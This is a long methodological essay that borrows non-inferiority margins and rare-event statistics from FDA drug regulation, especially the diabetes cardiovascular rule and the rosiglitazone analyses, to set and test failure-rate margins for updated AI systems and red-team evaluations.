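Both methods depend on *constancy*, the assumption that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. This assumption can fail even if the drug hasn't changed. ACE inhibitors, for example, reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now take other effective drugs as well, and the FDA says nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add as much benefit. If the old drug no longer helps, a new drug that doesn't work either can match it and pass the trial.

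Whether constancy holds also depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. For reteplase, another clot-dissolving drug, the FDA set the margin as a difference. Older trials showed that the comparison drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points, so the FDA required evidence that the death rate with reteplase was less than 1.05 points, half that reduction, above the rate with streptokinase. But death rates on placebo had been falling as general care improved, so the same relative benefit would mean a smaller reduction in percentage points. The FDA therefore used ratios for later drugs of this kind, including tenecteplase.

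### Why the method does not fit failure rates

The FDA states that its guidance makes no recommendations about using non-inferiority trials to evaluate safety. M1 measures a benefit that the old drug provides and the new one might lose. A reference AI configuration does not prevent failures in this sense, because the failures are its own, and there is usually no "untreated" version to show how many would occur without it.

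A regulator could create one by removing the reference's safeguards. Suppose the version without safeguards fails in 20 of every 10,000 runs and the reference fails in 2, so the safeguards prevent 90% of failures. By the tenecteplase calculation, a candidate would have to prevent at least half that share, or 45%. It could fail in up to 11 of every 10,000 runs, so the margin would be 11/2, or 5.5.

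The problem gets worse if the underlying model is more dangerous. If the stripped-down version failed in 200 of every 10,000 runs, the same calculation would allow the candidate to fail in 101, about 50 times as often as the reference. The FDA would probably require a drug to keep more than half of such a large effect. But the starting point is still wrong for AI, because a regulator who has accepted 2 failures in 10,000 has no reason to tolerate more just because the model would be more dangerous without its filters.

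The closer parallel is a trial that tests whether a drug causes harm. In such a trial, a ratio of 1 means the drug adds no harm, and there is no M1 to limit how far above 1 the margin can be.

### The rosiglitazone alarm

The best-known safety margins of this kind come from a rule for diabetes drugs. The FDA had been approving these drugs because they lowered blood sugar, which helps protect the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes, and lower blood sugar did not guarantee fewer heart attacks.

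In a background paper, the FDA (2018) describes several results that had caused concern. In 1970, researchers reported that patients on tolbutamide and a diet died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on the diet alone. In 2005, an analysis of muraglitazar, which the FDA never approved, found deaths, heart attacks or strokes in 1.47% of patients on the drug and 0.67% of the comparison patients.

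An alarm about rosiglitazone, a drug on the market since 1999, led to the rule. In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined the results of dozens of trials and reported an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.98. Critics immediately objected to their method because most of the trials were small and had few heart attacks. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, recalls testifying that the analysis deserved no weight in any decision. The FDA's advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market.

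The FDA remained under pressure, including from a congressional investigation. In July 2008, another panel voted 14 to 2 that the agency should require a long-term cardiovascular trial or equivalent evidence for every new diabetes drug, according to *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016). The FDA issued the rule that December.

### The two thresholds

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to compare cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes on the new drug with those in a control group. What happened next depended on the upper bound of the 95% interval for the risk ratio:

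| Upper bound before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data before it applies |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the company generally has to run a further trial to bring the bound below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

Approval also depended on the drug's overall balance of benefits and risks. The FDA added that an observed ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even with an upper bound below 1.8. With an upper bound just under 1.8, the lower bound would be about 1.25, so the drug would almost certainly raise the risk by a quarter or more. A rule based only on the upper bound would still allow approval. An AI regulator could likewise consider the observed ratio as well as the upper bound.

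The FDA did not explain in the guidance how it chose either number. The 1.3 can be traced to the 2008 panel, where most members considered an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable. That range was the panel's judgement, and the FDA's account of the meeting gives no calculation for it.

The margin of 1.8 is harder to explain as a judgement about harm. At a yearly event rate of 3%, a ratio of 1.8 would mean 24 extra deaths, heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients each year, and even a ratio of 1.3 would mean 9. These are the worst cases consistent with the data, not expected harms, but few doctors would consider 24 extra events tolerable for a drug whose proven benefit is lower blood sugar.

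Trial size explains the number better. According to the FDA slides that open with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018), a trial needs 122 events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8 when the drug adds no risk, and 611 events to rule out 1.3. Before the rule, the development programmes for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin had produced 40, 38 and 18 events. Companies could plausibly collect 122 before approval if they recruited sicker patients and followed them for longer. Collecting 611 would take more than 20,000 patient-years, which could delay a useful drug for years. Ruling out a ratio of 1.1 would take more than 150,000 patient-years.

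The two steps were probably a compromise between 1.3, which was roughly what the panel wanted, and 1.8, which companies could show without delaying approval. Other regulators did not think fixed margins were necessary. For example, the European Medicines Agency's similar 2012 guideline set none in advance, as *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015) notes.

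### What the trials found

When the FDA reviewed the rule in October 2018, companies had completed nine large trials. The slides report most results as *hazard ratios*, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups and can be read here much like risk ratios.

| Trial | Drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR | Saxagliptin | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | 0.96 | 0.80 to 1.16 |
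| ELIXA | Lixisenatide | 1.02 | 0.89 to 1.17 |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin | 0.98 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| EXSCEL | Exenatide | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| LEADER | Liraglutide | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| CANVAS | Canagliflozin | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| SUSTAIN-6 | Semaglutide | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.95 |

(The interval for EXAMINE is a 98% interval. The others are 95% or very close to it.)

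All nine drugs met the 1.3 threshold, and four reduced cardiovascular events. The highest upper bound was 1.17, so all would have passed even at 1.2, the strictest value in the panel's range. At 1.1, saxagliptin, alogliptin and lixisenatide would have failed. These results don't show whether 1.3 was the right threshold, because none of the upper bounds was close enough to test it.

The trials also revealed harms that nobody had set a margin for. In SAVOR, 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, against 2.8% on placebo, a ratio of 1.27 (interval 1.07 to 1.51). In SUSTAIN-6, patients on semaglutide had more eye damage (a ratio of 1.76), and in CANVAS, patients on canagliflozin had more amputations. The smaller trials before approval had missed all three problems.

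### Whether the rule succeeded

In 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk, even if earlier trials showed no sign of one. They voted 10 to 9 in favour. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), some who voted no objected mainly to the question's wording, and everyone wanted to simplify the rule. Most wanted to drop its two steps, and many supported a single threshold before approval, such as 1.5.

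The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) went further and replaced the thresholds with minimum amounts of data. Companies would need at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. They would also need at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with chronic kidney disease. When announcing the draft, the FDA (2020) said that companies had shown their new drugs did not carry excess cardiovascular risk, and that it now wanted broader safety information.

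The change was less drastic than it sounds. If 3% of patients had an event each year, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 120 events on the new drug alone, similar to the total that the old first step required. But patients in these trials may well be healthier, so they would have fewer events. The FDA could also still require enough events to rule out a particular level of risk when a drug raised a specific concern.

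Supporters of the rule can point to how much doctors learned. The trials of saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events, compared with a few dozen each before the rule. In 2016 the FDA approved empagliflozin for reducing cardiovascular deaths, the first approval of its kind for a diabetes drug. In AJMC's *Time for a New Goalpost in Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials, Kosiborod Suggests*, the cardiologist Kosiborod credits the large trials with changing treatment guidelines for patients who have both diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Nissen told Regier and colleagues that he would "fight like a demon" against any attempt to roll the rule back.

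Critics reply that the rule never caught a drug of the kind it was meant to catch. The original alarm over rosiglitazone also faded. The FDA lifted its restrictions on the drug in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial, and Turner takes this as a sign that the 2007 analysis had misrepresented the drug's risk of heart attacks. The first six trials alone enrolled about 59,000 patients. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association told Regier and colleagues that the trials had used enormous resources, in people, time and money, and had taught doctors very little about cardiovascular disease. Other specialists complained that the trials were too short and that their high-risk patients did not represent everyone who would take the drugs.

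A rule that never blocks anything may still be useful, since companies may have abandoned risky drugs before reaching the final trial, though nobody knows how many. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the rule made companies collect good data, and that most of its benefits came from the size of the trials rather than from the values 1.3 and 1.8. A regulator of AI might get similar benefits by requiring a minimum number of test runs, but it would still need a margin to decide which candidates pass.

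### Margins for common and rare harms

Planners of a safety trial can set a tighter margin without enrolling too many patients if they count a common outcome. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability* describes a planned trial of Cycloset, a diabetes drug, with a margin of 1.5. The main outcome was any serious adverse event, which the planners expected in 8% of patients on placebo. They needed 235 patients with such an event, so a trial of 2,991 people was enough. They also allowed a 5% chance of wrongly passing a drug whose true risk ratio was at the margin, instead of the usual 2.5%. Heart attacks and strokes were only a secondary outcome, so the 1.5 margin applied to a mixture of harms rather than to the most worrying ones.

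Trials of rarer harms have used wider margins than the 1.8 in the diabetes rule. REST, a trial of a rotavirus vaccine, used a much wider margin for intussusception, in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into the next and can block it. The safety trials of long-acting beta-agonists, which keep the airways open in people with asthma, used a wider margin for deaths and other severe asthma events.

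The number of events needed may again explain the size of the margin. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 patients a year, ruling out a ratio of 1.8 takes 122 events, or about 1.2 million patient-years. Ruling out a ratio of 5 takes only about 17 events, or 170,000 patient-years.

But a judgement about harm could justify the same margin. A fivefold rise in a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people adds 4 cases per 10,000, while a 1.3-fold rise in one that affects 3% adds 90. Rarity makes a loose ratio both more necessary and easier to defend, so readers cannot tell from the size of a margin alone which reason decided it. Regulators should therefore publish their reasoning along with the number.

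This is also a reason not to borrow a margin from medicine. Medical precedent would suggest a loose margin for AI failures at a rate of 2 in 10,000, because they resemble the rare harms. But the AI service may handle hundreds of millions of requests, and its developer can run more tests without recruiting patients.

### A margin from the number of extra harms

The most direct way to choose a margin for AI is to start from the number of extra harmful failures that would be tolerable. The margin is then 1 plus the ratio of that number to the number of such failures that the reference causes in real use.

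Suppose an AI agent completes 600 million runs a year, and a failure means deleting a file without permission. The reference fails in 2 of every 10,000 test runs, and the test tasks are a hundred times as dangerous as ordinary work.

1. The failure rate in real use is 2 in a million, so the reference causes 1,200 failures a year.
2. Most deleted files can be recovered. If 1 failure in 20 destroys something for good, the reference causes 60 permanent losses a year.
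3. The regulator decides that it would tolerate at most 30 more permanent losses a year. At 1 in 20, that is 600 more failures.
4. The margin is 1 + 600 ÷ 1,200 = 1.5.

This calculation translates 1.5 into 30 permanent losses, which lets people who aren't statisticians join the argument.

The 30 losses are the most the regulator would accept, and it should expect fewer. A candidate that passes with an observed ratio of 1.10 would probably cause about 120 extra failures, or 6 permanent losses.

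The difficulty is the factor of a hundred. A regulator needs it to derive the margin from a number of harms, though not to test a candidate against that margin. If the test tasks were only 30 times as dangerous as ordinary work, the reference would cause 4,000 failures a year and the margin would be 1.15. If they were 300 times as dangerous, the reference would cause 400 failures a year and the margin would be 2.5. A regulator who cannot narrow the factor within that range cannot honestly claim to have derived a margin of 1.5 from harm counts. Monitoring the reference in use would narrow the range, and its developer should be able to do this because the reference is already deployed.

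### A margin from the benefit of the change

People accept a somewhat worse result on one measure when it brings a benefit elsewhere. The FDA allows a larger M2 for a drug with an important advantage, and the researchers in the Swedish mammography trial based their margin of 1.2 on a trade-off between missed cancers and radiologists' workload.

For AI, the calculation needs an exchange rate between benefits and failures. Suppose a developer loosens a filter, and the agent completes 500 more harmless requests per million runs. If the regulator considers one unauthorised deletion as bad as 500 blocked requests, the benefit is worth 1 extra failure per million runs. The reference fails 2 times per million, so the new configuration may fail 3 times, which gives a margin of 1.5. If a deletion is as bad as 1,000 blocked requests, the margin is 1.25, and if it is as bad as 100, the margin is 3.5.

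No experiment can determine the exchange rate between benefit and harm, and a developer has an interest in a generous one. The people who benefit may also differ from those harmed. A user might accept a few more deleted files in exchange for faster answers, but a colleague whose files the agent deletes gets no benefit from the faster answers.

Considering benefit is still useful despite these problems, because it implies that a change that benefits nobody outside the company does not justify a margin above 1. Applied literally, this rule would block almost every such change, because a candidate exactly as safe as the reference would pass a margin of 1 only about 2.5% of the time. A regulator might reasonably allow a margin slightly above 1 for routine maintenance and require evidence of a benefit for a larger one.

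### A margin from ordinary variation

A regulator could also look at how much failure rates have varied between versions it has already accepted. If past updates regularly changed the rate by 20% in either direction without anyone objecting, it might seem odd to reject a candidate for being 10% worse.

Part of that variation is due to chance. If two configurations with identical true failure rates each produce about 128 failures, the observed ratio will fall between 0.78 and 1.28 in 95% of comparisons. A regulator has to subtract this chance variation before setting the margin, or the margin will be too loose.

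What remains may still be a bad guide. Past increases may have drawn no objections because nobody noticed them. A developer whose releases vary widely would also get a looser margin than a careful one, which is the wrong incentive.

Run-to-run variation is more useful for checking whether a margin is practical. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unchanged models, the results differed by up to 2.75 percentage points, so a model compared with itself would often have failed a 1-point margin. A regulator who faces this problem can improve the test or accept a looser margin, but should not present the looser margin as a finding about how much harm is acceptable.

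Harm counts are the best of these three starting points because harm is what the regulator is trying to limit. The regulator can then reduce the margin if the change offers little benefit, and compare the margin with ordinary variation to see whether anyone could meet it.

### Objections to having a margin at all

Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained that M2 was "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in the FDA's draft guidance on non-inferiority trials. The FDA offered no new definition in the final version. The complaint is fair, and the invented calculations above have the same weakness, because someone still has to choose the 30 permanent losses or the exchange rate.

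A partly arbitrary margin can still be criticized. Anyone can check whether 30 losses implies a margin of 1.5, and publishing the confidence interval lets people who prefer another margin apply their own. Greco and colleagues suggest using a relative margin and an absolute one together, which makes the result less dependent on the choice of scale. They also found that in most of the heart trials whose verdict changed with a recalculated margin, the researchers had not interpreted their results cautiously, so the problem is partly how researchers report results that narrowly pass.

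A more serious objection is that the party hoping to pass often proposes the margin. This already happens in AI research, where developers usually choose how much worse their own method may be. The remedy is for the regulator to set the margin, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs, but the FDA's advisers came to dislike applying one rule to every drug regardless of the warning signs. A regulator could publish a default margin and require developers to argue publicly for any exception before testing begins.

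In 2007 Silvio Garattini and Vittorio Bertele argued in *The Lancet* that non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests. They thought companies should have to show that a new treatment is better in some way, and that patients should not risk getting a worse treatment so that a company can sell one shown only to be not much worse.

One reply is that a treatment that is "not much worse" on one outcome can have a real advantage on another, such as fewer side effects. Another is that a margin is a limit on uncertainty, not permission to do harm, since even a drug that is exactly as good as the old one needs some margin to pass. These replies work only when the new product gives patients an advantage.

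For AI, the part of the objection about trial participants mostly disappears, because a failure in a properly isolated test harms nobody. The part about people who use the product afterwards becomes stronger, because patients can discuss a drug's risks with a doctor, whereas people affected by an AI agent may not know that it has changed, or even that it exists. In drug policy, a 1995 US government statement, which the FDA quotes in its guidance, called it essential for a new therapy to be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease is life-threatening, or is contagious and could seriously harm others. By the same logic, an AI regulator should allow smaller margins for failures that are irreversible or that affect people who never chose to use the system.

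### Whether cheap test runs justify tighter margins

If medicine uses loose margins mainly because of trial size, AI developers have less justification for them. At a baseline of 2 failures in 10,000 runs, collecting the 256 failures needed for a margin of 1.5 takes 1.28 million runs across both configurations. A margin of 1.3 takes about 3.1 million runs, and a margin of 1.1 takes about 23 million.

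At 10 cents a run, these tests would cost about $130,000, $310,000 and $2.3 million. Moving from a margin of 1.5 to 1.3 would be a minor expense for a large developer. But if each run is a long agent task that costs $5, the same tests would cost $6.4 million, $15 million and $116 million, and few developers could afford to test every update even at a margin of 1.5. Regulators can therefore expect tighter margins for bad answers to single questions than for mistakes that emerge only after hours of work.

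More runs reduce only sampling error. Williams and colleagues' simulation gave a harassment ratio of 1.4, but the ratio in real use was 2.2. Running the simulation ten times as often would have made the estimate of 1.4 more precise without bringing it closer to 2.2. More runs also wouldn't correct a grader that misses more failures from one configuration than from the other. When errors of this size are possible, a margin of 1.1 implies more precision than the test has, however many runs support it.

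When runs cost a few cents each, a regulator should reject sample size as a reason for a margin of 1.8 or 2, and can reasonably require 1.3 if the harm calculation supports it. Below 1.3, developers would probably do better to spend the money on more realistic tasks and more accurate grading than on more runs.

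## What happens to a ratio when failures are few

The test has to produce enough failures to check whatever margin a regulator chooses, because the precision of a ratio depends on the number of failures and very little on the number of runs.

If failures are independent, a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 from one test to the next, which is 10%. A count that averages 4 varies by about 2, which is 50%. In general, a count that averages *a* varies by about √*a*, so the variance of its logarithm is roughly 1/*a*. The variances of the two counts add up. If the candidate fails *a* times and the reference *b* times:

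variance of the log ratio ≈ 1/*a* + 1/*b*

This is the log-ratio formula from earlier without the terms for the number of runs, which are negligible when failures are rare. The table shows the 95% interval when both configurations fail equally often.

| Failures of each configuration | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 to 3.45 |
| 20 | 0.54 to 1.86 |
| 50 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| 128 | 0.78 to 1.28 |
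| 500 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

The smaller failure count largely determines the variance of the log ratio. If the candidate fails twice and the reference fails 1,000 times, the variance is 0.501, and a million more reference failures would lower it only to 0.500.

With three failures for the candidate and two for the reference, the formula gives an interval of 0.25 to 9.0. This is too narrow, because the formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate at such small counts. The exact interval is 0.17 to 18, so the candidate's failure rate could be anywhere from about one-sixth of the reference's to 18 times it. If neither configuration fails, the ratio is undefined.

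### The exact test

The exact test avoids the approximation by asking how the failures are split between the two configurations. Suppose that both have the same number of runs. If they are equally safe, each failure is as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin toss. If the candidate fails *R* times as often, the probability that any given failure is the candidate's is:

*R* ÷ (1 + *R*)

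If both configurations run the same number of trials and the candidate's failure rate is exactly 1.5 times the baseline's, each failure has a 60% chance of being the candidate's. The p-value for a margin of 1.5 is the probability, at that 60% chance, that the candidate would have as few of the observed failures as it did, or fewer. The candidate passes if the p-value is at most 2.5%.

Suppose the candidate never fails and the reference fails four times. The chance that all four failures would come from the reference is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, so the candidate narrowly misses passing. With five reference failures, the chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and the candidate passes.

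| Candidate failures | Fewest reference failures for a pass at a margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 16 |

The fewer failures the reference has, the harder it is for a candidate to pass, and a looser margin helps only a little. A candidate with no failures can pass only if the reference fails at least four times at a margin of 2, or three times at a margin of 5. If the reference fails only once, the margin has to be at least 39. If it never fails, no candidate can pass at any margin, because the data cannot rule out that the reference's true failure rate is almost zero.

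In a test with 10,000 runs of each configuration, the reference in the running example will fail fewer than five times about 95% of the time, and the candidate then cannot pass, whatever its own results. A candidate exactly as safe as the reference would pass only about 1% of such tests. The laboratory would need 40,000 runs of the reference just to have a 90% chance of seeing at least five failures.

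*Exact Rate Ratio Test* (Fay, 2022) provides free software for the test and describes it as "uniformly most powerful unbiased". Roughly, this means that no other unbiased test with the same error rate passes good candidates more often.

Wei, Wang and Yin (2022), in *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, compared five kinds of 95% interval for vaccine trials with 10 to 500 cases. The exact interval's coverage (how often it contains the true value) was always at least 95%, but the log-ratio interval's coverage was sometimes only 87%. Critics of exact methods nevertheless consider them too cautious.

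For a safety regulator, the worst error is an upper bound that falls below the true ratio, which should happen at most 2.5% of the time. In Wei and colleagues' calculations, the exact method always stayed within that limit, and the log-ratio formula had an error rate of up to 2.8%. The rate reached 5% for the *mid-p* method, which narrows the exact interval by counting only half the probability of the observed result, and 8.6% for one of two Bayesian methods. The calculations covered vaccines that prevent at least half of cases, so error rates could differ for ratios near 1.5.

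Wei and colleagues recommend the exact method once there are 60 cases and accept mid-p below that for its narrower interval. A regulator should be more cautious about mid-p, because it would let a candidate with no failures pass after four reference failures instead of five, and it relaxes the standard most when there is the least evidence.

### How many failures a test needs

A laboratory can calculate beforehand how many failures it needs for a 90% chance of passing a candidate that is exactly as safe as the reference. Let *D* be the total number of failures and *M* the margin.

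1. Each configuration should have about *D*/2 failures, so the variance of the log ratio is 2/*D* + 2/*D* = 4/*D*, and the standard error is 2/√*D*.
2. To pass, the logarithm of the observed ratio has to be at least 1.96 standard errors below ln *M*.
3. The true log ratio is 0, and the observed one will be less than 1.28 standard errors above it 90% of the time.
4. So ln *M* has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for *D* gives:

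*D* ≈ 42 ÷ (ln *M*)²

The number of runs follows from the baseline rate.

| Margin | Total failures | Runs of each configuration at a 1% baseline | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,264 | 63,200 | 632,000 | 6,320,000 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 30,550 | 305,500 | 3,055,000 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 12,800 | 128,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 | 61,000 | 610,000 |
| 2.0 | 88 | 4,400 | 44,000 | 440,000 |

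The running example has a baseline of 0.02%, so it needs half as many runs as the last column shows, which is 640,000 of each configuration at a margin of 1.5.

These figures assume a true ratio of 1. With a margin of 1.5, a candidate that is actually 20% safer than the reference needs only about 108 failures in total for a 90% chance of passing. One that is 20% worse, which is still within the margin, needs about 850. Developers who expect the candidate to be slightly worse should plan for more than three times as many runs as the table shows.

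Medical researchers often plan trials around the number of events, because the number of patients needed depends on a guess about the baseline. Marso, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, needed 122 events to test a margin of 1.8. They expected about 2% of patients to have an event each year and enrolled 3,297 people. Events in the placebo group were about twice as common as expected, and the trial recorded 254 in total, more than the 122 it needed. If events had been half as common as planned, the same number of patients would have produced far too few.

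Vaccine trials commonly avoid this risk by continuing until they reach a fixed number of cases, as Wei and colleagues describe. An AI laboratory could do the same by running the two configurations alternately on the same tasks until they had failed 256 times in total. The power would then stay at about 90% whatever the baseline was. But the laboratory would not know in advance how many runs it would need, and if both configurations were extremely safe, the test might never finish. The laboratory would therefore need to set a maximum number of runs and decide beforehand what happens if it reaches that maximum.

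### How the rosiglitazone ratio moved

The alarm over rosiglitazone came from an odds ratio of 1.43 based on few events. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials, with 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 patients in the control groups. Dividing the overall heart attack rate on rosiglitazone by the rate in the control groups instead gives a ratio of 0.94, slightly in the drug's favour.

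Both calculations are correct. The data set in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with rare events* (Böhning, Mylona and Kimber, 2015) includes the counts for the two largest trials, ADOPT and DREAM, and subtraction gives the rest.

| Trials | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | Heart attacks in control groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 of 2,895 (1.42%) | 1.31 |
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 of 2,634 (0.34%) | 1.67 |
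| The other 40 | 44 of 11,469 (0.38%) | 22 of 6,754 (0.33%) | 1.18 |
| All 42 added together | 86 of 15,560 (0.55%) | 72 of 12,283 (0.59%) | 0.94 |

ADOPT lasted four years, so its patients had more time to have a heart attack, and it had twice as many control patients as rosiglitazone patients. Most of the other trials were much shorter, and together they had more rosiglitazone patients than control patients. Adding up the patients and heart attacks across all the trials therefore compares rosiglitazone patients mostly from short trials with control patients who more often came from a long one. Nissen and Wolski avoided this by comparing patients only within each trial and then combining the results.

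An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by running the candidate mostly on easy tasks and the reference mostly on hard ones. Running both configurations the same number of times on every task prevents this mistake.

Nissen and Wolski left out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes, because an odds ratio cannot be calculated for them. Critics argued that leaving them out exaggerated the danger. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found 54 eligible trials, 16 of them without a heart attack. To include all 54, they measured the difference in risk instead of the ratio, and the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

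In some trials, the groups also differed in the other drugs they took. Keeping only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference had the opposite effect. Friedrich and colleagues found that the evidence on heart attacks became stronger (p = 0.01) and the increase in cardiovascular deaths also became significant (p = 0.03). They concluded that either result could be significant or not, depending on which reasonable method was used.

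A trial with no events in either group is evidence that the difference in risk is small, but it contains no information about the ratio. Böhning and colleagues showed this with 56 trials and the Mantel–Haenszel method, which adds up weighted events across trials before dividing. The ratio for heart attacks was 1.28 (interval 1.01 to 1.61). Dropping the 15 trials without heart attacks changed nothing. Dropping another 26, in which only one group had heart attacks, lowered the ratio to 1.21 (0.95 to 1.54), which was no longer significant.

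Each test task here is equivalent to a trial. If a laboratory runs both configurations equally often on every task, the Mantel–Haenszel ratio is the candidate's total failures divided by the reference's. Tasks on which neither configuration fails don't change the ratio, but the calculation must include tasks on which only one fails.

### Adding half a failure

Some methods calculate a ratio for each trial before combining them, which is impossible if a group has no events. The usual fix is a *continuity correction*, which adds a small number, typically 0.5, to every count.

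In one rosiglitazone trial, 2 of 357 patients on the drug had a heart attack and none of the 176 control patients did. Adding half a heart attack to each group gives a ratio of 2.47, with an interval from 0.12 to 51. Adding a tenth instead would give a ratio of about 10, so the result depends largely on the invented fraction.

The correction can also create a spurious difference. If a laboratory runs a candidate 300 times and the reference 100 times without any failures, adding half a failure to each makes the candidate look three times as safe. Corrections proportional to group size avoid this. When Friedrich and colleagues applied the standard correction to the rosiglitazone trials, most results were far from statistically significant. Exact methods and corrections designed to reduce bias gave results similar to the original ones.

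Later data did not settle the matter. Healio's *Rosiglitazone increases CV risk especially HF events* (2020) reports an analysis that used individual patients' records where available. The odds ratio was 1.17 for heart attacks. The evidence of harm was clearer for heart failure, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). Results were similar with two different continuity corrections.

| Analysis of heart attacks | Ratio | 95% interval |
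|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| Böhning and colleagues, 56 trials | 1.28 | 1.01 to 1.61 |
| Böhning and colleagues, only trials with heart attacks in both groups | 1.21 | 0.95 to 1.54 |
| Patient records, reported by Healio | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |

Rosiglitazone would have failed on the original analysis and passed on the other three with a margin of 1.8, but it would have failed on all four with a margin of 1.3. The analyses cover different sets of trials, so differences in method do not explain all of the variation in their results.

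The estimates for deaths were just as unstable. Nissen and Wolski found a 64% increase in cardiovascular deaths, based on 39 deaths versus 22. NEJM Clinician describes a reanalysis that used other methods and estimated an increase of 17% to 51%. An editorial reproduced by NATAP, a patient advocacy group, warned that "a few events either way might have changed the findings".

The formula 1/*a* + 1/*b*, applied to 86 and 72 heart attacks, gives an interval of 1.05 to 1.96 around 1.43, close to the published one. So the interval accounts for chance but not for the analysts' choices, which also moved the estimate. The remedy is to decide before the test which runs count, how to combine tasks and what to do about zeros.

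### What a clean result can show

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful answers at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. Suppose a regulator fears that a model fails at rate *p* and would accept a lower rate, *r* × *p*. A clean result is more likely if the lower rate is the true one, so it shifts the odds towards safety. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the odds that the model has the higher rate are multiplied by:

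((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *r* × *p*))ⁿ

To reduce those odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were, a laboratory needs about this many clean runs:

*n* ≈ −ln *τ* ÷ (*p* × (1 − *r*))

When the acceptable failure rate is half the feared rate, reducing the ratio tenfold takes 458 runs without a failure if the feared rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has enough requests for only the first of these.

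A small test is also easy to pass by luck. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. After a clean result on AdvBench, the developer can claim only that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence.

Kaur also rearranges the formula to find the failure rate below which no affordable test is large enough. With at most 100,000 runs, even halving the odds is impossible if the feared rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence. But the budget of 100,000 runs is an assumption, and the limit depends on how much developers are willing to spend. With 640,000 runs, it falls to about 2 in a million.

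The formula omits how often an acceptable model would produce a clean result, which matters to developers. In the running example, the feared rate is 3 in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is 2 in 10,000. A tenfold reduction in the odds takes about 23,000 clean runs, but a candidate with the acceptable rate would complete that many without a failure only 1% of the time. When the acceptable rate is half the feared one, as in Kaur's examples, the chance is 10%. A rule that required clean results would reject most of the candidates it was meant to pass, so a test of a ratio should allow for failures and count them.

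Comparing two models takes more data than judging one. Kaur calculates that if the baseline failure rate is 1%, detecting a halving of that rate with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model, even with a 5% error rate instead of the stricter 2.5%. A comparison using AdvBench would detect such an improvement only 23% of the time. AdvBench can therefore be large enough to support a claim that one model rarely fails but far too small to support a claim that one model is safer than another.

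All of Kaur's limits assume roughly independent runs, but real benchmarks often contain many paraphrases of the same request. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a benchmark's effective sample size is only about 29% of its nominal size. Kaur also warns against counting every attempt by a human attacker as a separate trial. Someone who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has carried out one trial of an attack strategy.

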